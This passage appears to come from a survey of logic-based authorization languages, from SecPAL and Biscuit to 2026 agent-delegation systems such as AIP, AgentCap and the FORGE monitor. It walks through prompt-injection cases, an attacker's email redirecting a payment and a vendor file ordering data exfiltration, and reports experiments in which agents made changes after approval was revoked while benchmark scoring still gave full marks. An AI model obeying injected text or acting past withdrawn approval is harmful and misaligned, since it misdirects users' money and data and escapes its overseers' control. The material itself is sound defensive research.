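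Hallett and Aspinall (2016), in *AppPAL for Android*, did roughly what DeTreville had suggested and gave SecPAL a fixed vocabulary for one purpose, deciding which apps a phone may run. In their example, Alice uses her own phone for work and lets her employer, Emma, decide:

```
'alice' says 'emma' can-say inf App isRunnable.
'emma' says App isRunnable
    if 'no-tracking-policy' isMetBy(App),
       'reputable-policy' isMetBy(App),
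       'anti-virus-policy' isMetBy(App).
```

Constraints in the policy can start other programs, such as a virus scanner, and use their results. On a Nexus 4 phone, checking a chain of delegations took 0.01 seconds for 10 principals, one second for 100, and 89 seconds for 1,000. Policies for apps need only a few delegations.

Hallett and Aspinall also compared four privacy profiles from an earlier survey with the apps on 44,000 people's phones. Very few people kept to any profile most of the time. The survey had covered different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people don't enforce their preferences by hand. Hallett and Aspinall nevertheless thought it unrealistic for most users to write a formal policy, so they proposed that users subscribe to policies written by experts, as people do with ad blockers' filter lists.

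### Telling a refused requester what is missing

The Virginia service did not tell users why it refused their requests. Its existing client programs were not written to receive a reason, and Humphrey and colleagues found it hard to produce one from any logic-based language. An engine can explain why it permitted a request by showing the proof, but a refused request has no proof.

Becker and Nanz (2007), in *The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies*, proposed a solution. Deduction starts from the available statements and asks whether the request follows. Abduction starts from the request and asks which additional statements would make it follow. Suppose Alice asks the computing cluster to run dbgrep but forgets her credential:

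```
1  Cluster says STS can say0 p is a researcher
2  Cluster says p can execute dbgrep if p is a researcher
```

Assertion 2 requires "Cluster says Alice is a researcher", which the engine can derive from "STS says Alice is a researcher" using assertion 1. That second statement is missing, so an ordinary engine refuses the request. An abductive engine that may assume statements by STS returns it as the missing credential. The administrator has to limit what the engine may assume, because otherwise "Cluster says Alice can execute dbgrep" would also be a correct but useless answer.

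The search can have many answers. If assertion 1 had `can say∞`, Alice could bring a statement from STS, a delegation from STS to a second server together with that server's statement, or a longer chain. The search therefore needs extra conditions to make sure it ends.

Abduction also helps with collecting credentials. An SD3 engine contacts other parties while it evaluates a query. *Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering* (Becker, Mackay and Dillaway, 2009) first computes a description of all the missing credentials, without contacting anyone, and then collects them in a single pass. *Interactive Access Control for Autonomic Systems* (2008) concludes that the server should ask for the credentials it needs, because a client may hold the right ones without knowing it and servers are unlikely to publish their policies.

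Each such question reveals part of the policy. The method also works best for monotonic policies, where what is missing is always something the requester can add. If a refusal depends on a negated condition, the true explanation may be that someone else has blocked access, a fact that had to stay hidden under Becker's health-record policy.

### Missing credentials and simple roles

Besides usability problems, the Virginia team had trouble getting the signed statements it needed. The university's certification authority already put email addresses into certificates, so access based on email addresses was easy to set up. But certification authorities do not normally certify that one user may act as another, so the team had to write those statements itself. It also had to build a web service to store them, because existing clients could not carry them. Every trust management language depends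 on organizations such as universities, banks and employers signing statements that software can read, and a better language does not give them a reason to start doing so.

Simple roles were also often good enough. To keep students away from some files, the team first wrote a query containing "not", which required special code in the file server. It then replaced the query with a list of permitted roles, since the university's directory had only eight roles. But the popularity of simple rules doesn't prove that they were all people needed. Inglesant and colleagues interviewed 45 people who worked with grids and found that data owners were adopting all-or-nothing policies because nothing better was easy to specify.

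SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts what each program may do, is a clear counterexample to the usability explanation. Its default policy was nearly 40,000 lines long. Hashimoto, Tsuii and colleagues (2026) argue in *Policy Description Language for Authorization Using Logic-Based Programming*, a translation of a 2010 paper, that nobody can easily judge the combined effect of so many rules. SELinux spread anyway because specialists write the policy, which comes with the operating system.

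No study has compared these explanations. The lack of credentials seems the strongest explanation, partly because the most widely used successors serve a single organization that already holds the facts it needs, and they have no *says* operator.

| Design | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Rego | Datalog-style rules, with "not" | recursion, *says* |
| Zanzibar | roles defined through other roles | signed credentials, general rules |
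| Cedar | conditional permissions and prohibitions | recursion, new predicates, *says* |
| Biscuit | recursive Datalog, signed rules | "not" inside rules |

### Rego: Datalog without recursion

Open Policy Agent, which the company Styra released in 2016, is a general policy engine that other programs consult before they act. Its documentation describes its language, Rego, as inspired by Datalog and extended to nested data. The purchase-order policy could look like this:

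```
allow if {
    input.action == "approve"
    input.user in data.above[input.submitter]
    not data.suspended[input.user]
}
```

The calling program supplies `input`, and `data` contains stored facts. Rego's compiler rejects recursive rules, so the policy can't define `above` in terms of itself. Whoever writes the policy has to store the complete management chain or call a built-in function that follows links. The ban on recursion also guarantees that every Rego policy is stratified.

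Negation is still dangerous in Rego. If the list of suspended employees fails to load, `not data.suspended[input.user]` succeeds, and a suspended manager can approve the order. Rego also has a function that sends web requests during evaluation, so a decision can depend on whether another server responds.

### Zanzibar: roles in one database

Google's Zanzibar stores access rights for services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues described it in *Zanzibar* (2019), and one of them, Mike Burrows, had also helped develop the 1993 calculus with *says*. An entry in Zanzibar connects an object, a relation and a user or group:

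```
doc:plan#viewer@group:eng#member
```

Every member of the group `eng` may therefore view the document `plan`. In RT, this would be the inclusion `plan.viewer <- eng.member`. A service can also let anyone who may view a folder view the documents in it, which corresponds to RT's linked role `plan.viewer <- plan.parent.viewer`. Google keeps all the entries in its own database, so Zanzibar doesn't need RT's signatures. Requesters also can't withhold entries, so Zanzibar can offer exclusion.

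Outdated copies of permission data can cause errors. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then adds a document to it. A server with an old list would show Bob the new document. To prevent this, Zanzibar issues a token that marks a point in time, and the service that holds the document stores the token with the new version. Later checks must use permission data at least that recent. Binder's freshness constraints had the same purpose, but Zanzibar keeps checks fresh across trillions of entries and answers 95% of requests within 10 milliseconds.

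### Cedar: what giving up recursion buys

Amazon released Cedar as open source in 2023, and now also uses it in a gateway that checks AI agents' tool calls. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids. Cedar refuses a request unless some policy permits it and none forbids it. Here is the purchase-order policy again:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { resource.submitter in principal &&
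       resource.submitter != principal };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { principal.suspended };
```

The operator `in` follows a hierarchy that the application supplies, in which Dev is under Chloe, Chloe is under Ben, and Ben is under Ana. `in` also counts everyone as under themselves, so without the `!=` condition Dev could approve Dev's own order. The hierarchy must not contain a cycle.

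Suppose the company rewrites these policies and wants to know whether the new version permits anything that the old one refused. Cedar's analyzer can answer this for Cedar policies, although no algorithm can always answer it for two general Datalog programs. The analyzer builds a formula that is true of any request that the new version permits and the old one refuses. It then gives the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If someone had deleted the `!=` condition, the solver would return a request in which Dev approves Dev's own order.

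The hierarchy is the difficult part, because the solver has to consider companies of every size. It must apply the rule that if x is under y and y is under z, then x is under z. If the rule is stated for all x, y and z, the solver might never finish. But a Cedar policy has no recursion or loops, so it can refer to only a fixed number of people and objects, which in the example are the principal, the resource and the submitter. The analyzer states the rule for only those three, and this is enough for a correct answer about every possible company.

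Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that translating and solving such a question took about 75 milliseconds on average. They also found that Cedar decided requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego and 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, an open-source system modeled on Zanzibar. Cedar's own developers chose and ran these tests.

Questions about Cedar policies, like the containment questions in RT's security analysis, can take very long to answer in the worst case, but the solver always has a finite problem. The tradeoff is that a Cedar policy cannot define a new recursive relation or accept a rule from another organization as BankB's customers needed.

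The developers also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed 4 bugs in the program that checks policies for errors, and that automated testing found 21 more across Cedar. The design also carries a risk, because Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, even a prohibition. If a suspended manager's record lacks the field `suspended`, the second policy causes an error and the manager can approve the order. Cedar's checker can catch this in advance if the company has declared which fields each record must have.

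### Biscuit: restrictions that the holder adds

Biscuit, which Geoffroy Couprie started at the hosting company Clever Cloud, comes closest to the older languages. It is a format for tokens that contain signed Datalog, and some designers of agent protocols have adopted it. In this version of the file-server example, the server has given Alice a token, and she restricts it before passing it to the cluster:

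```
// block 0, from the file server
right("read", "/project/");

// block 1, which Alice adds
check if operation("read");
check if resource($f), $f.starts_with("/project/data/");
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-31T00:00:00Z;
```

Alice does not have to contact the file server, because the token includes a key for adding the next block:

1. The server creates a new pair of keys. It signs block 0 and the new public key with its own permanent key, and puts the new secret key in the token.
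2. Alice creates another pair. She signs block 1 and her new public key with the secret key from the token, then replaces that secret key with her new one.
3. When the cluster presents the token, the server verifies block 0 with its own public key, and block 1 with the public key in block 0.

The cluster can add a third block in the same way, but it can't remove Alice's without the secret key that she took out. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can extend it.

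For each request, the server adds facts about the operation, the file and the time, and applies its own policy. Every check in every block must succeed. The engine records which block each fact came from, much as Binder records who stated each one. By default, the server's policy uses only facts from block 0 and from the server itself, so Alice gains nothing by adding `right("write", "/")` to her block. An additional block can therefore only restrict the token, so every transfer is an attenuation.

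In SecPAL, Alice's credential named the cluster, but a Biscuit token works for anyone who has it, including a thief, unless a check ties it to a particular holder. A holder's rules could also overload the service, as in Binder, so Biscuit's main library by default stops evaluation after 1,000 facts, 100 rounds or one millisecond. Each block has an identifier for revocation, and revoking a block cancels every token built on it. Alice can restrict a token offline, but revoking it requires the service to obtain the list of revoked identifiers.

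## Agents that delegate to other agents, 2025 to 2026

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to pay her bills. The assistant passes the work to another company's billing agent, which calls a payment service. Two protocols dominate this kind of exchange. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, to find and call tools on a server, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to give tasks to other agents. The payment service has no record of the billing agent, just as the bookstore had no record of the student. But the intermediaries are now language models, and anyone whose text they read may be able to influence them.

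### What current systems check

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, 41% of which let anyone call their tools. Another 29% accept a fixed key, and 30% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The researchers could run complete tests on 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. They had to leave out 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls, so the sample may lack the best-protected ones.

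*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no built-in limits on delegation, so a sub-agent can receive every right its parent has. Under MCP's authorization rules, each token works at only one server and expires soon, but an agent has no way to narrow a token's permissions before passing it on, and there is no record of the agents it has passed through. Dantuluri and Sundi ran their test only on LangGraph and inspected the code or specification of the others. They also work for VotalAI, which sells protection against such problems. Their result for the toolkits is still plausible, because none of the three is presented as an authorization system.

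Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, write that MCP and A2A standardize authentication and coarse permissions, while newer research designs tie authority to individual operations. Industry standards are at an early stage. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), in early 2026 Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, which cryptographically ties an agent's purchase to a person's authorization. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication, has begun work on agent standards, and the US standards institute NIST has proposed a demonstration project.

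### Four requests to a payment service

SecPAL can already express what Alice wants. The payment service, Pay, accepts her delegations for payments of up to 500 euros. Alice lets her assistant authorize payments by other agents up to 200 euros, but the assistant may not pass this power on. The assistant then authorizes the billing agent, Biller, to pay the electricity company:

```
1  Pay says Alice can say∞ p can pay n to r if n ≤ 500
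2  Alice says Assistant can say0 p can pay n to r if n ≤ 200
3  Assistant says Biller can pay 150 to PowerCo
```

Assertions 1 and 2 are safe under SecPAL's exception for delegation. But SecPAL rejects a general permission such as `Biller can pay n to r if n ≤ 150` as unsafe, so the assistant has to sign permissions that name the amount and recipient of each payment.

When Biller asks to pay PowerCo 150 euros, the service derives its decision in five steps:

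```
4  [∞] Pay says Alice can say∞ Biller can pay 150 to PowerCo
         from 1, by cond
5  [∞] Alice says Assistant can say0 Biller can pay 150 to PowerCo
         from 2, by cond
6  [0] Assistant says Biller can pay 150 to PowerCo
         from 3, by cond
7  [∞] Alice says Biller can pay 150 to PowerCo
         from 5 and 6, by can say
8  [∞] Pay says Biller can pay 150 to PowerCo
         from 4 and 7, by can say
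```

The service has to use `can say∞` for Alice, because her statement in step 7 already depends on the assistant. Here are the decisions for this request and three others, each with a different statement in place of assertion 3:

| Signed statement | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant says Biller can pay 150 to PowerCo | allowed | every step succeeds |
| Assistant says Biller can pay 300 to PowerCo | refused | step 5 fails, because 300 is more than 200 |
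| Biller says Helper can pay 150 to PowerCo | refused | step 6 fails, because the assistant has not said this |
| Assistant says Biller can pay 150 to Account66 | allowed | every step succeeds |

For the 300-euro payment, Biller could ask Alice to sign the statement herself. The service would accept it because her own limit is 500 euros.

Biller can't pass its right to Helper, a third agent, even with the assistant's consent. If the assistant signs `Biller can say0 p can pay n to r if n ≤ 200`, the engine can derive that the assistant says Helper can pay, but only with flag ∞, and Alice's assertion requires flag 0.

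Each of these limits applies to a single payment. The assertions don't prevent Biller from paying the same 150 euros ten times, so the service also has to record payments and check that record, as DynPAL's rules do.

### The confused deputy

Account66 belongs to an attacker, who sent Alice an email with hidden instructions to pay the electricity bill to a new account. This is prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect an agent by placing instructions in content it reads. The assistant read the email and signed the statement. It had the right to sign, the amount was within both limits, and every signature was genuine. The derivation differs from the one for PowerCo only in the value of r.

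The assistant has become a confused deputy, a program that holds a valid right and is tricked by someone without that right into using it for them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 as an argument for capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens for specific permissions. With capabilities, a program can act on a client's request using only the token the client supplies. This remedy fails here because the attacker supplies only text, and the assistant creates the permission itself.

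Alice could restrict the recipients:

```
Alice says Assistant can say0 p can pay n to r if r is a payee, n ≤ 200
Alice says PowerCo is a payee
```

This blocks Account66, but it also blocks every new supplier until Alice adds them to the list. If she lets the assistant maintain the list, the attacker can use the same email to ask it to add Account66.

The trick can also come from another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks a second agent that has it to act. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. Helper could do this after being refused, by sending Biller a message instead of a credential. SecPAL's flag 0 controls whose signed statements count, but not whose messages an agent follows.

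Limits on delegation reduce the damage an attacker can do by taking over a sub-agent. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that narrows an agent's rights at each step, and simulated 2,000 such takeovers. With an ordinary token, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, the attacker could perform 1.5 on average. That average depends on the small size of the simulated tasks, not on the size of the environment. In Alice's case, the attacker can obtain up to 200 euros per payment and can't do anything else with her account.

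### Agent Identity Protocol: Biscuit for chains of agents

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which carries delegation chains over MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. The protocol uses a signed 356-byte token for a single step and Biscuit tokens for longer chains, with a block for each delegation.

Alice's software would sign block 0 for the assistant, listing the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum of one delegation. The assistant adds block 1, which names Biller, states the purpose of the delegation, and may narrow the permissions. Delegating to Helper would require block 2, but a second delegation exceeds the maximum. When Biller finishes, it can add a block that records the result and the cost, although this is only Biller's own account unless someone else countersigns it.

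The software generates the Datalog checks from a few settings, so users don't have to write any:

```
check if tool($t), ["pay"].contains($t);
check if budget($b), $b <= 20000;
check if depth($d), $d <= 1;
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-05T18:00:00Z;
```

AIP's budget is in cents because Biscuit's Datalog has no fractions. Each token has a ceiling, but the service does not add up what an agent has spent, so other software has to stop an agent from making ten identical payments, even if each is under the ceiling. Zhou and Zhang describe one design, Bounded Agents, that handles this by keeping a history and a budget for the whole session.

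Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to a token. A token with five delegations takes up to 2.4 kilobytes, and checking it took 0.45 milliseconds in Prakash's Python version and 0.75 in the Rust version. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, extending and checking tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. These tests ran on one machine, without real network delays, but the language model would still take up most of the total time.

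Prakash also ran six scripted attacks 100 times each: using a forbidden tool, delegating too often, replaying an expired token, using a token signed with the wrong key, omitting the purpose, and altering a token. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the attacks but not the excess delegation or the omitted purpose. It has no field for either, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The 600 attempts are also closer to six separate tests, because each script was repeated 100 times.

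None of the scripts used prompt injection. Prakash lists misuse within a token's scope as a threat that AIP does not address, so the payment to Account66 would go through. Work on A2A chains has similar gaps. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prototype for a four-party workflow that rejected 14 of 15 attack scenarios, but the experiment did not cover agents that find each other during the task.

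### Set intersection instead of a Datalog engine

Every service that accepts AIP's longer chains has to run a Datalog engine. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects to this, and to interpreting policy again at every step. In its design, each agent has a signed identity card with the largest set of permissions it can ever use. When an agent creates another agent, the new card's permissions must be a subset of those on its creator's card, and it can't expire later than that card. The design also limits the length of the chain, and revoking one card revokes every card below it.

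When agents A and B work together, they receive the permissions

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

where S_policy is the set that B's own policy would grant to A. If the assistant may read mail, book travel and pay, while Biller may read invoices and pay, the session allows only payments. Checking this takes signature verification and a comparison of lists.

The objection has more force as a point about complexity, since AIP's measurements rule out speed as a problem. Prakash also names the Datalog engine as a possible target for attacks, and recommends the four generated checks as the default for all deployments. Those checks are membership tests and comparisons that use no recursion and derive no new facts, so a service could perform them without Datalog. AIP's more advanced settings do allow recursive rules. A policy such as EPub's, which accepts students of any accredited university,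 would need rules that combine statements from several parties, but neither paper shows that agents need such policies.

Intersecting the agents' permissions also protects against an agent using a more powerful one to do something it isn't allowed to do itself, because a session can't include a permission that either agent lacks. The drawback is that an assistant without payment rights can't have a specialist with those rights make a payment for it.

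InterSAGE has a larger drawback. All its identity cards depend on a Global Agent Registry, whose root key everyone must trust, whereas trust management began as a way to avoid a central list. Zou and colleagues present an architecture without benchmarks, so nobody can yet compare its overhead with AIP's. They too treat an agent's misuse of its permissions after a prompt injection as out of scope, and regard it as a failure of the language model.

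*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) avoids Biscuit for a different reason: its public-key signatures take more computation and its tokens are larger. The agents in *CAPMAS* use Macaroons, an older kind of token that a holder can restrict by adding a condition and computing a new keyed hash. Delegating this way was 30 times faster than OAuth's token exchange, which contacts a central server for every delegation. However, checking a Macaroon requires the original secret, so services have to ask the central server to validate each token. That may suit a single company, but Alice's assistant, the billing agent and the payment service share no such server.

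### AgentCap: a depth counter that must fall

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, put a gateway between agents and their MCP tools. The gateway accepts a call only with a token for one action on one resource, which expires quickly and covers a fixed number of calls. If an agent delegates its token, the new token's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy these conditions:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

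Here, a is the action, r is the resource, b is the number of calls, e is the expiry time and d is the number of further delegations allowed. Since d falls at every step, every chain ends. The gateway checks the whole chain back to the original token before each call.

SecPAL's designers doubted that a numeric limit could resist renaming, but the renaming attack on Delegation Logic fails against AgentCap. In that attack, Charlie evaded the limit with a rule about a second predicate. An AgentCap token has fields and no rules, so Biller can't state that permission for `pay2` implies permission for `pay`, and the gateway rejects a delegated token whose action differs from its parent's. A policy author, but not a delegate, could recreate the problem by listing one operation under two names with different limits. Without rules, a token also can't carry a condition such as BankB's rule about card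 companies.

In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge a delegated right or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds. But delegation stays within one session under one policy, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work. AgentCap avoids the renaming attack partly because it doesn't attempt delegation between independent parties, which Delegation Logic was designed to support.

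Unlike AIP and InterSAGE, AgentCap could block the payment to Account66, through a check unrelated to delegation. Its policy can mark a payment's recipient as a protected argument, and the gateway then rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content, such as an email. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts prompt injections into office and banking tasks, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks from 33% to 0% on GPT-5.4 and from 46% to 5% on the older GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments or data fields that the policy had not marked. When there was no attack, GPT-5.4's task success rate was 7.2 percentage points lower with AgentCap, because the gateway also blocked some legitimate calls.

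### What a service must remember in order to revoke

Alice may want to revoke her agents' authority while they are working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a revocation in the middle of a long task has to interrupt the agents, so a check at the start is not enough. AIP's first version mostly relies on tokens expiring, which should take less than an hour. An identity document can name a revocation list, but Prakash's software does not enforce that list.

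Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, asked what a system has to remember to handle revocation correctly. Suppose a company lets a manager's agent, M, export data, and M extends this right to another agent, E. A second company has done the same, but has also given E the right directly. In Datalog, both could use these rules:

```
may_export(X) :- grant(company, X).
may_export(X) :- grant(Y, X), may_export(Y).
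```

In both companies, the rules derive that M and E may export data. Then M, the manager, leaves, and each company revokes its grant to M. E must lose access in the first company and keep it in the second. A service that had stored only the `may_export` facts could not distinguish the two cases.

The number of such cases grows quickly. Suppose the company authorizes the first of N agents, and each agent authorizes the next. N(N − 1)/2 extra grants could skip ahead in this chain without changing who has access now. With ten agents there are 45 such grants, and each can be present or absent, which gives 2⁴⁵ combinations, or about 35 trillion. Choi and colleagues proved that for any two of these combinations, some series of revocations leads to different decisions.

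A service that doesn't support revocation needs only one bit per agent and right, to record whether the agent has access. Supporting revocation makes the memory grow with the square of the number of agents, N. If each agent may receive a right from only one other, the memory grows roughly as N log N, but no agent has a second grant to fall back on. Chained tokens such as Biscuit's shift most of this record to the holder, who presents the whole chain with each request. An agent with two independent tokens can use the second if the first is revoked. VERA, another design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a graph of delegations and lets an agent continue while at least one independent path to it remains valid.

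Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models can keep track of permissions themselves. Each test paired two histories that had the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation, and a model had to get both right. With the full history, GPT-5.6 succeeded on 30 of 32 pairs. With a 256-token extract, it succeeded on none, but the two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have done better.

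In a harder test, two smaller models received the events in batches and could keep notes of up to 1,024 tokens, enough to hold the complete list of current grants.

| Information when answering | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| exact list of grants | 94 of 96 pairs | 88 of 96 |
| full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| the model's own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

Some notes omitted a grant on which another depended. Other notes were good enough for a simple program to reach the right decisions, but the model still answered incorrectly. It is safer to keep the record outside the model and enforce it there. In 128 runs where the authorization check was only advisory, Qwen made eight unauthorized attempts, and all eight took effect. In another 128 runs, where a reference monitor made the check mandatory, Qwen again made eight unauthorized attempts, but the monitor blocked them all.

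### Checking again at the moment of the action

Even a correct record doesn't help if the service checks it too early. An agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing a change, and submit it after someone has withdrawn the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes a change must check, in the same indivisible operation, that at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that change.

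"Complete" rules out a mistake that separate checks allow. Suppose approval 3 covers an update to ticket 42 at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live, and version 8 is current. In Datalog, the mistake can be a single variable:

```
may_update(T) :- covers(A, T), live(A), given_at(B, V), version(T, V).  % wrong
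may_update(T) :- covers(A, T), live(A), given_at(A, V), version(T, V).  % right
```

The first rule permits the update when A is approval 3 and B is approval 4, although no live approval covers version 8. The second rule requires a single approval to meet every condition. Both rules pass Datalog's safety check.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about agent products in which an approval did not cover what the agent did. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, and the product went beyond what was approved, for example by running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after something changed, such as a script being rewritten. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

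In a further experiment, an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed while agents were working on 18 tasks. Each agent had instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. The table shows the number of unauthorized changes in 36 runs without a final check. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's interface refused some of the runs.

| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can ask for the status |
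|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent could not discover the change, so the first column partly reflects the setup. The last column is more informative. Most models had a tool that would have revealed the problem but often didn't use it, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 34 of 36 runs.

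Agents also fixed bugs in real software with OpenHands, a coding tool, and then published the result. Someone withdrew approval to publish after the agent had read it. A service that didn't recheck the approval published all 12 unauthorized versions from GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models, while a service that rechecked it published none. After the refusals, the agents usually published to a test site for which they had separate permission, as their instructions suggested. Standard scoring can hide such violations. On three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the five models made unauthorized changes in every run with a late revocation, and the official scoring gave them full marks.

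The final check is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation that the approval service issues for one exact change. Choosing among justifications added less than a millisecond to a process of about 50 milliseconds. If Alice revokes her approval after the service issues a reservation, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce that risk but can also block valid work. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none could use a reservation within 100 milliseconds, while about 99% succeeded with a one-second limit if they were changing different records.

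## Rules over what an agent has read and done, 2025 to 2026

When Alice's assistant authorized the payment to Account66, it had the right to do so and every signature was genuine, but the account number came from an attacker's email. No credential shows where the number came from, so a guard could have caught the mistake only with a record of what the assistant had read. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, a monitor that keeps such a record and applies Datalog rules to it. They released an earlier version as PCAS and cite Binder, SecPAL and DKAL among its forerunners.

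### The event graph

FORGE records messages, tool calls and their results as events, and connects two events with an edge if one may have influenced the other. A result depends on the call that produced it. FORGE treats a language model's reply as depending on every message in the conversation the model received, because nobody can tell which of them it used. Some edges will therefore represent influences that never happened, which can cause unnecessary refusals, but a missing edge can hide an attack.

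When several agents work at once, a chronological list of events doesn't show which events influenced which. Suppose one agent reads a secret at 10:01 and another sends an email at 10:02. The email is suspicious only if information passed from the first agent to the second, in which case a chain of edges connects the two events. An action's provenance is the set of events that lead to it through such chains.

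A rule that follows chains of any length needs recursion. The main example of Palumbo and colleagues has five rules, where `depends_on(E, F)` means that event F may have influenced event E:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
secret(E)  :- sensitive_input(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).
deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
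```

The recursive rules work like the one for `above` in the purchase-order policy and pass each label from event to event. The last rule blocks any message to an outsider that may have been influenced by untrusted text and may contain a secret.

Before each action, the engine derives everything that follows from the rules and the current facts. If the results include `deny(a)`, the monitor blocks action `a`. If they include `allow(a)` but not `deny(a)`, the monitor lets the action proceed. If they include neither, the monitor applies a default that the operator chose in advance, which either allows any action the rules don't deny or blocks any action they don't allow.

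### The vendor document

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a document from an outside vendor. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an attacker's address, and the agent obeys it.

| Event | What happens | Tainted | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | a system message configures the agent | | |
| v1 | the user asks for the summary | | |
| v2 | the agent calls `read_file` on the vendor's document | | |
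| v3 | the file system returns the document | yes (given) | |
| v4 | the agent calls `read_file` on an internal file | yes | |
| v5 | the file system returns the internal file | yes | yes (given) |
| v6 | the agent tries to email an outsider | yes | yes |

The engine derives `tainted(v6)` and `secret(v6)`, then `deny(v6)`, which blocks the email. The rules also mark v5 as tainted because the vendor's text may have led the agent to open the internal file, even though nobody tampered with that file.

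The agent can still email the summary to a colleague, because the last rule covers only outsiders. If it had never opened the internal file, it could also email the vendor. The model doesn't have to detect the attack. When the monitor refuses an action, it returns the reason so the agent can try something else.

If the monitor decided before the record of v5 reached the engine, the email would look harmless. FORGE therefore numbers the updates to the graph, and the engine waits until it has received the updates for everything that led to the action.

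### What the guarantee depends on

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never happens if the policy derives a denial for it. This rests on two assumptions:

- **Complete mediation:** every action that the policy covers passes through the monitor before it takes effect.
- **Faithful observation:** the facts given to the engine correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved.

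FORGE inserts its own code at the points where an agent framework calls a model, runs a tool or sends a web request. Agent code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses the monitor, which breaks the first assumption. The second assumption can fail if a method starts several tasks internally, because one of them may use a message before FORGE has recorded it. The guarantee also excludes policies that let an agent alter the monitor's process or rules. FORGE does not block harmful actions that the policy permits.

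### Credentials, provenance and "not"

FORGE still uses credentials. Its monitor verifies a certificate, login token or API key and derives the user's identity and roles from it. The monitor also bases decisions on provenance facts, which no outside party signs because they come from the monitor's own record. A rule can therefore require both that the user has a certain role and that an approval came before the action. FORGE has no *says* operator, and outsiders can't contribute rules as they can in Binder. The system's operator alone writes the policy, so it is easy to check that the policy is stratified.

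Stratified negation is part of FORGE's policy language. In one demonstration, a coding agent may publish its changes with the command `git push` only after a security scan has covered every edit:

```
covered(E)   :- recent_edit(E), scan_passed(S), depends_on(S, E).
uncovered(E) :- recent_edit(E), not covered(E).
deny(A)      :- push(A), uncovered(E).
```

Here `depends_on` includes indirect influence. A scan that ran before an edit doesn't depend on that edit, so the agent can't scan first and change the code afterwards. When the agent wrote a search page that was open to database attacks, FORGE refused the push. The agent ran the scanner, which found the flaw, then repaired the page and could publish after the remaining scans. The published rules treat a scan as passed if its output contains the text "PASS" anywhere, so a failed report that quoted a variable called `PASSWORD` would also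 count as a pass.

Palumbo and colleagues describe Datalog with stratified negation as a long-standing foundation of logic-based authorization, and name Cassandra, Binder, SecPAL, DKAL and Soutei as systems that adapted it. This is wrong for Binder, which has no negation. SecPAL allows negation only in queries, and Cassandra can express it only by counting facts. The original RT languages, which Palumbo and colleagues do not list, also have no negation.

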